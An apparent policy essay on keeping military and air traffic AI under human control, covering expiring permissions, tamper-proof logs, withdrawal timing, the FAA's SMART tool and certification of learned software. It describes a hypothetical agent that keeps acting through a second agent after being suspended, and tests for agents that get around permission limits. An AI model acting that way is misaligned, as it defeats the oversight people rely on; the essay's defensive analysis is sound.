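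### What an AI agent on a network would need

Many military AI agents will never control a weapon. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes an imaginary logistics agent that redirects shipments using unreliable data. An operator suspends it and the screen confirms the order, but the agent had already passed part of the job to a second agent, which keeps issuing changes. People need to be able to stop the consequences in time, whether or not the software meant to disobey.

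Such an agent should start with permission for one task, and that permission should expire. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends expiring credentials for exercises, so that an AI helping with a war game cannot later send its invented reports to a real headquarters. Expiring access would also have helped with the contractor's agent on NIPRNet. If its access had expired daily, someone would have had to renew it about 60 times in two months, although a careless person might have automated the renewals.

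Testers can give the agent a job it can finish only by exceeding its permissions. The agent passes if it stops and reports the problem, and fails if it gets around the restriction, even if the result is good. Testers should also try every credential after it expires, including those the agent passed to other programs.

The systems that grant permissions and carry out commands should record the agent's actions in storage that the agent cannot change or delete, so that commanders do not have to rely on the agent's own report. To test the records, one team could use the agent's account to perform a secret list of actions, including a few forbidden ones, and then try to alter the log. A second team would try to reconstruct the list from the records alone, and any action missing from their list would reveal a gap in the records. Eurasia Review argues that if records are missing during a real operation,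 commanders should reduce the agent's authority until they can show that the agent is under control, instead of waiting for proof of harm.

Staff also need to withdraw a system's authority before a bad instruction does irreversible damage. Suppose they have four minutes. They take 60 seconds to notice the instruction, 90 to decide, 20 to send the withdrawal and 30 to confirm that every process has stopped. The total is 200 seconds, which leaves 40 to spare. If one withdrawal in 20 takes five minutes to get through, the average sending time rises only from 20 seconds to 34, which is still within the 40-second margin, but the slow withdrawal arrives after the damage is done. Programmes should therefore report their slowest times, measured with the network overloaded and some connections down.

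The Eurasia Review article reports that during tests in the summer of 2026, the UK's AISI noticed unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was quick enough in a laboratory, but would be far too slow to stop a drone already approaching its target. Where people can't react in time, they have to set limits beforehand and enforce them with equipment the AI can't alter. One method is to make the AI's authority expire unless a person renews it, so that a broken connection stops the AI.

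Withdrawing an AI system is only realistic if staff can do its work themselves. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people who only approve a machine's actions lose the skill to supervise it. Its example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that often halted with unexplained errors. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, even though a person confirmed each treatment.

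A headquarters could test its staff by switching off the AI without notice during an exercise and measuring what they can still do after an hour and after a day. The staff don't need to match the AI's speed, but if they cannot supply units or track nearby aircraft without it, a commander will hesitate to switch it off in a real emergency. The headquarters should repeat all of these tests whenever the AI gets a new model, new tools or new permissions.

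### What the safeguards cost, and who resists them

Every check gives a genuine order another chance to fail. If a drone must receive a signed mission, a second officer's approval and a weapons code, and each gets through 99 times in 100, the drone acts on 0.99^3, or 97 per cent, of genuine orders. In a force of 1,000, about 30 drones would stay idle. That may be acceptable for a planned attack, but the delay could cause more deaths than the safeguard prevents when a battery is defending a city or an enemy is jamming the force's communications.

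In 1956, when communications were poor, President Eisenhower began giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, first against bombers attacking American territory and later in response to other major attacks if they could not reach the president in time. By the 1960s, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson cut these orders back in 1968, and Knight-Boyle reports that the last known permission of this kind ended in 1992. Kehler said it ended because "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made it easier to wait for the president. Drone commanders may again face the poor communications that Eisenhower did, because an enemy can jam their links.

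Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity of command and containment, since both protect their control against hackers and misaligned systems. Soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, who usually have to agree to it. That expectation seems right for whoever is at the top, but the history of coded locks on nuclear weapons suggests that officers further down may resist even integrity of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Engineers changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link partly to make it sound less restrictive. Officers eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons were safer to spread among more bases, which made them harder for an enemy to destroy.

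Containment may also be less popular than Torges expects. Running several different models means paying for several sets of tests, repairs and training, and the Pentagon has been replacing separate systems with Maven.

A legislature would probably have to require a second vote over the use of an automated force before any one person controls that force. Someone who already controls it can refuse the safeguard and has the means to resist anyone who tries to impose it.

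## What air traffic protections would have to do

No country is publicly known to let an AI direct airliners in flight, but the FAA does use AI to plan traffic. In September 2026 it began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for this. SMART has only advisory access, so its errors affect a flight only if people pass them on.

### What SMART does and who approves its advice

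The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes two linked systems that the FAA hired the company Air Space Intelligence to supply. The first, Flow Management Data and Services, will replace the decades-old software that the FAA's command centre uses to match the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle. The second, SMART, works inside the first. It predicts where flights will bunch up and recommends other routes or departure times, mainly before take-off.

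SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths and airport capacity. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* also lists controller staffing and air traffic control communications. The House Democrats who asked for the audit feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is a familiar fault of chatbots, which use generative AI, but SMART uses predictive AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* SMART is more likely to make a wrong forecast, for example of a storm's path, which looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

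The FAA says SMART can't change a flight's route without a person's approval. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or reject them. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART has no connection to ERAM, the en route computer system, or to STARS, its counterpart at approach facilities.

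That separation should keep a software fault in SMART from spreading to controllers' screens, but it doesn't stop people from accepting a bad recommendation. Local managers are useful reviewers because they know their own airspace, but they may have no other forecast to compare with SMART's. Airline dispatchers, who plan the routes, could be another check. However, Air Space Intelligence also makes Flyways AI, which dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers use, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). If the two products share methods or data, a dispatcher's agreement with SMART is weaker evidence than it appears.

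The FAA could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and counting how many reject it. In a 9 October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override. Without such records, nobody can tell whether staff approve recommendations after careful review or because of automation bias.

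### The controllers' view, and a short trial

Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, was fairly positive about the FAA's SMART tool in April. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes him saying that people would separate aircraft, and that they lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". But by the September launch, the union said it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not judge the effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

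The complaint is about being left out, not about the technology itself. The October letter said some frontline staff had heard of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. House Democrats later cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, and the FAA declined to discuss the matter publicly (CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*). If true, that would matter more than most technical faults, because the people who use a tool every day are usually the first to notice its mistakes. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO that he did not expect SMART to go rogue, but he doubted it would do much to ease the shortage of controllers.

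The FAA had planned to evaluate SMART around Washington for 90 days, but on day 50 it extended the tool to all 22 en route centres. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that airlines and others wanted to test it on routes elsewhere. Asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready, he named none, and pointed instead to its separation from controllers' systems and to a safety officer assigned to the project (MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*).

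By then SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of more than 45,000 in the United States. If one recommendation in 1,000 caused a serious problem, the chance of seeing no such problem in 180 flights would be 0.999^180, or about 84 per cent. The FAA would need about 3,000 rerouted flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that SMART can save fuel, but it provides almost no evidence about rare errors.

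### Trials of AI that directs aircraft

Britain's Project Bluebird is more ambitious. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter began it in 2021 to develop an AI that could control a section of British airspace in live trials. The researchers built a digital twin, a simulation of the airspace based on real flight records, in which AI agents practise assigning headings, heights and speeds to aircraft. They have also tested agents on a simulator course for trainee controllers, where human instructors judged the results.

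That test is demanding, but it is designed for people. An instructor who passes a trainee can assume that the trainee will also cope with unusual situations the course didn't cover, such as a pilot who answers an instruction with a confused question. Nobody can assume this of an AI agent, which may handle a crowded sector well and then fail at something any human would find easy.

The natural next step is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data but its instructions are never sent. This tests the agent on real weather and real pilots without risk to passengers. But if the agent instructs an aircraft to turn and the human controller leaves it on course, the traffic no longer matches the agent's plan, so the trial can't show what the agent's later instructions would have led to. Researchers have to work that out in simulation.

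Eurocontrol's centre at Maastricht has been developing a system called ARGOS, which would handle simple flights and leave complicated ones to controllers. Simple flights are the easiest to check, but controllers who no longer handle them get less practice, and they would have to handle every flight if the system failed.

### Approving software that has learned from data

The FAA both runs American air traffic control and oversees its safety. Before a new system enters service, FAA staff write a safety risk management document that records what could go wrong and how they will control each risk, and they make a formal in-service decision. The October letter asked whether SMART had gone through both steps and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review. AVweb noted that the FAA's announcement of the November expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

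The usual standard for safety-related software on the ground is DO-278A, published by the American standards body RTCA. Developers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the code back to a requirement, and then test the program against the requirements. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence they need. If the requirement is to warn a controller when two aircraft will come within five miles of each other, a reviewer can find the lines that calculate the distance and check them. The method can miss faults, as the British flight-plan failure of 2023 showed, but an engineer can usually find the faulty step afterward and correct it.

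Training a model sets thousands or billions of numbers, which together produce each answer. A reviewer can't trace a behavior nobody asked for to one part of the model, as they might trace it to particular lines in ordinary software. Testing every line of the model's code proves little, because the same arithmetic runs for every input. Retraining the model on new data may improve most answers but spoil a few that used to be right, so earlier tests are weak evidence that the retrained model works correctly.

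Mathematical proof can help with small models. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that an experimental collision-avoidance program for unmanned aircraft would always give certain advice in some defined situations and never give certain advice in others. The program consisted of 45 neural networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Large models have far more neurons, and good advice about a crowded sky is hard even to define mathematically.

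The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which imposes no requirements, proposes introducing AI in small steps, starting where failure does little harm. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test learned AI before each release, but learning AI could behave differently after passing its tests. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, since responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it.

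The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance. Its 2024 document sorts AI into three levels: assistance to people, teamwork with people, and advanced automation. For the first two, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data cover them, test the model on separate data, and monitor it in service. Part of the evidence for safety therefore comes from the data rather than the code. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. Under the 2024 levels, SMART would probably count as assistance. An agent that issued its own instructions under light supervision would belong at the third level, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

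A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, already requires American agencies to treat AI used in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before use, train its operators and complete an impact assessment with independent review. Lawmakers asked whether the department had put SMART in this class. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes SMART, says it is not "AI for air traffic control". If officials agree, SMART could avoid the stricter rules because a person always approves what it proposes, even though it can influence traffic across the whole country.

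### Backups that fail differently

To protect against loss of data, air traffic control needs a second system that a fault in the first can't affect. After the November ground stop, the FAA switched off a suspect function on about 60 routers, according to FedScoop. Bedford told Congress that the FAA was behind schedule on a secure digital network to replace the failing one and on a common software platform for control facilities. He said the agency urgently needed $10 billion for large items such as these, part of a $50.1 billion request.

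The administration wants a mesh network, in which each site connects to several others, so that data can go around a cut cable. That would help prevent outages like those in New Jersey and Texas, where severed lines stopped flights. It might not stop a flood of messages, which could spread through the extra routes. Controllers would still need a separate link on different equipment, with enough capacity for the radar and radio they use to land aircraft already in the air.

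The common platform has a similar drawback. ERAM and STARS are different programs, so an unusual flight plan that disables one may leave the other running. With a single platform, one mistake could affect towers, approach facilities and en route centres together, just as one mistake in Maven could affect all its users. A simpler display from another supplier, fed directly by radar, would preserve some variety in the software.

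Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy on 2 December that in aviation redundancy "is a requirement", according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. In November, her Democratic colleagues had already called for the FAA to stop installing the new routers until it had independent validation, a tested switch to backup and a way to undo each change (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026)). Tests of the switch to backup should include a backup line full of bad messages, which is what happened in November, as well as a main line that has gone silent.

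SMART needs a backup too. For now, traffic managers could return to their old methods if it failed. That will be harder once the new flow-management system has replaced the old one, so the FAA should keep the old methods usable until it has tested a replacement for them.

### Checks on data that look right

To catch false data, controllers need a source that locates the aircraft in a different way. Besides radar, they can use multilateration, in which several ground stations time the arrival of the same transponder signal. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if an aircraft reports a position ten nautical miles from its real one, the arrival times can differ from those expected for the reported position by tens of millionths of a second, which the equipment can easily detect.

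Software that combines these sources should show when they disagree instead of averaging them. If radar and a jet's own broadcast give positions ten miles apart, the average will be five miles off even if one of them is correct. If the screen shows both positions with a warning, the controller can ask the pilot where the jet is and keep other traffic away from both positions in the meantime.

Congress's main proposal, a response to the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, would give pilots another way to spot traffic near an airport. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz announced a tentative agreement to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. But the broadcast positions still come from the same navigation satellites, so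 the equipment would add little protection against interference with satellite navigation. It also depends on other aircraft broadcasting, which the army helicopter in the Reagan National collision was not doing.

AI can provide a useful second opinion. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecast could have helped planners find routes around it. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to show SMART's forecast beside the FAA's usual one, so that planners can see when the two differ and check again.

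### A limit on how much one adviser can change

An advisory system that is only slightly wrong can do harm if the error affects many flights at once. Suppose a storm blocks a route and SMART recommends moving 30 flights through a neighbouring sector that has room for 12 more. Managers at three facilities each accept ten flights. Each decision looks sensible on its own, but together they put 18 too many aircraft in the sector. The command centre would probably notice, but it would be relying on the same forecast that SMART used.

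A fixed limit would stop the recommendations at 12 until the sector's own staff agreed to take more. A separate program should enforce the limit by simply counting aircraft, so that an error in SMART could not raise it. This would make 18 flights wait, perhaps unnecessarily. That seems acceptable, since a delay on the ground wastes fuel and tests people's patience, but a controller who is overloaded once the flights are in the air has fewer options.

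The FAA has used limits of this general kind. In June, one of its certification advisers described a "bounded introduction" of SMART, confined to traffic at 24,000 feet and above (Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026)). The Washington trial was limited by region until the FAA lifted that limit early. Neither limit caps how many flights can move at once, and the two December hearings do not appear to have produced a proposal for such a cap.

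### People who can work without it

Controllers already train to work without radar, and traffic managers would need similar practice without SMART. A facility could plan one busy day a month by the old methods and compare the delays with those on busy days planned with SMART. If the gap kept growing, either the staff would be losing the skill or the schedule would have become too tight to run without the software.

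Practice requires enough staff, and the FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short. Bedford told the House that the agency would need more controllers. Boston 25 News' *Senate Democrats demand clear-cut answers on what caused grounding of planes* reports that the $50.1 billion request mostly covers equipment and buildings, including five new control centres and work on up to 140 towers. Some of the best protection against a faulty display may be a second controller with time to check it, and new buildings don't provide one. SMART's developers could have used help from union representatives. Encouragingly, Bedford said union representatives are working "side by side with management" to evaluate the common platform, according to Townhall's *Fund the New Air Traffic Control System in Full* (2026).

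### Control over contractors and updates

Duffy admitted to senators that the FAA had overseen its network contractor, L3Harris, but "not to the level we should have". He said people with the right technical skills are hard to hire. Duckworth replied that the FAA must supervise contractors at every step or change the contract. The same day, the department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and whether the company had misrepresented them. L3Harris disputes Duffy's claim that it withheld test logs and says it welcomes the investigation (ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)).

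Bedford promised "better surveillance on our contractor", according to Texas Public Radio, but a supervisor beside the technician in Arkansas might have known no more than he did about the fault in the fibre line. Equipment can also react faster than either of them. The faulty router caused roughly 200 connection attempts a second. A neighbouring device that cut off any newly connected device after 20 attempts could have confined the trouble to one site almost at once. If a technician then wanted to force the change through, the network could require approval from an FAA engineer elsewhere who could see its wider effects.

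The same discipline should apply to AI models. A new version of SMART could run beside the old one for several weeks while staff examine every case where the two disagree. It could then replace the old version at one facility before the rest. The FAA should be able to restore the previous version within minutes. Sixty-eight routers worked before one failed, so success at a few sites should not by itself justify moving quickly to all of them.

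### The boundary with the military

These protections would not protect an airliner from a weapon that the FAA does not control. Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for what it said would be ten days, then reopened it the next morning. Duffy said the government had responded to drones flown by a Mexican cartel. The Associated Press and other news organisations, citing people familiar with the matter, instead attributed the closure to an anti-drone laser used near Fort Bliss, next to the city. They reported that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use the laser before the FAA was satisfied that it was safe for passenger aircraft.

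The second account explains the closure better. Cartel drones often cross that border without causing an airport to close, and a brief incursion would hardly require a ten-day closure, but a dispute over a laser that its owners meant to keep using might. Both accounts could be partly true if the operators believed they were aiming at a drone, although some reports said at least one target was a party balloon. About two weeks later, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, southeast of El Paso, to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection. No public account blames AI for either incident. Both were failures of coordination and identification, and faster automated weapons would leave less time to correct such failures.

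On 28 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. Under its main provisions, according to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials should grant interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. An official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the counter-drone task force. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

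Hegseth has reason to move quickly, because unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and slow approval can leave troops undefended. The memo also does not change the rules on using these weapons. But it makes refusing approval harder than granting it, because a safety officer who refuses has to justify the decision to an organisation whose job is to field the weapons.

The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. A laser that is safe on a desert range may not be safe five miles from a runway, so whether it gets a new review depends on whether officials treat the airport as a material change. The same is true of radio equipment, such as the counter-drone gear that apparently caused the false collision warnings near Reagan National in 2025. The memo supports Project Spectrum Strike,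 an AI-enabled tool that automates radio frequency approvals. The tool could prevent such conflicts if it has complete data on civil aviation equipment, but without that data it could approve conflicting frequencies faster.

The FAA can't order the military to stop using a weapon. The law that lets the Pentagon act against drones near its sites requires the defence secretary to coordinate with the FAA if aviation safety might be affected, but it doesn't require the FAA's consent. The FAA's strongest power is over civil traffic, which it used at El Paso to clear airliners from the area because it could not stop the laser. Only the chain of command, from the local commander up to the president, can order the weapon off. Congress can change the rules, but too slowly to help an aircraft already on approach.

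Congress has both loosened air traffic protections and worked on strengthening them. The defence law passed in December 2025 loosened restrictions on military helicopter flights around Washington, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FAA Chief Briefs House, Senate on ATC Status*. In November 2026 Cantwell said negotiators had agreed on the civil parts of the new aviation safety bill but not on the military ones. That month DefenseScoop reported that several agencies had signed a memorandum of understanding on countering drones without compromising civilian safety. Such agreements help when both sides want to cooperate, but at El Paso the two sides disagreed.

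A stronger rule would let the FAA veto the peacetime use of any counter-drone weapon within a set distance of a civil airport, except during an attack. The Pentagon could reasonably object that a drone may reach its target before the FAA responds. The two agencies could settle most cases in advance by agreeing on directions in which a laser may not fire, frequencies that a jammer may not use, and a direct line between the weapon's crew and the local control tower. The weapon could enforce the first two limits automatically. A controller who sees an airliner turning towards the beam should be able to tell the weapon's crew to cease fire, and the crew should have standing orders to obey.
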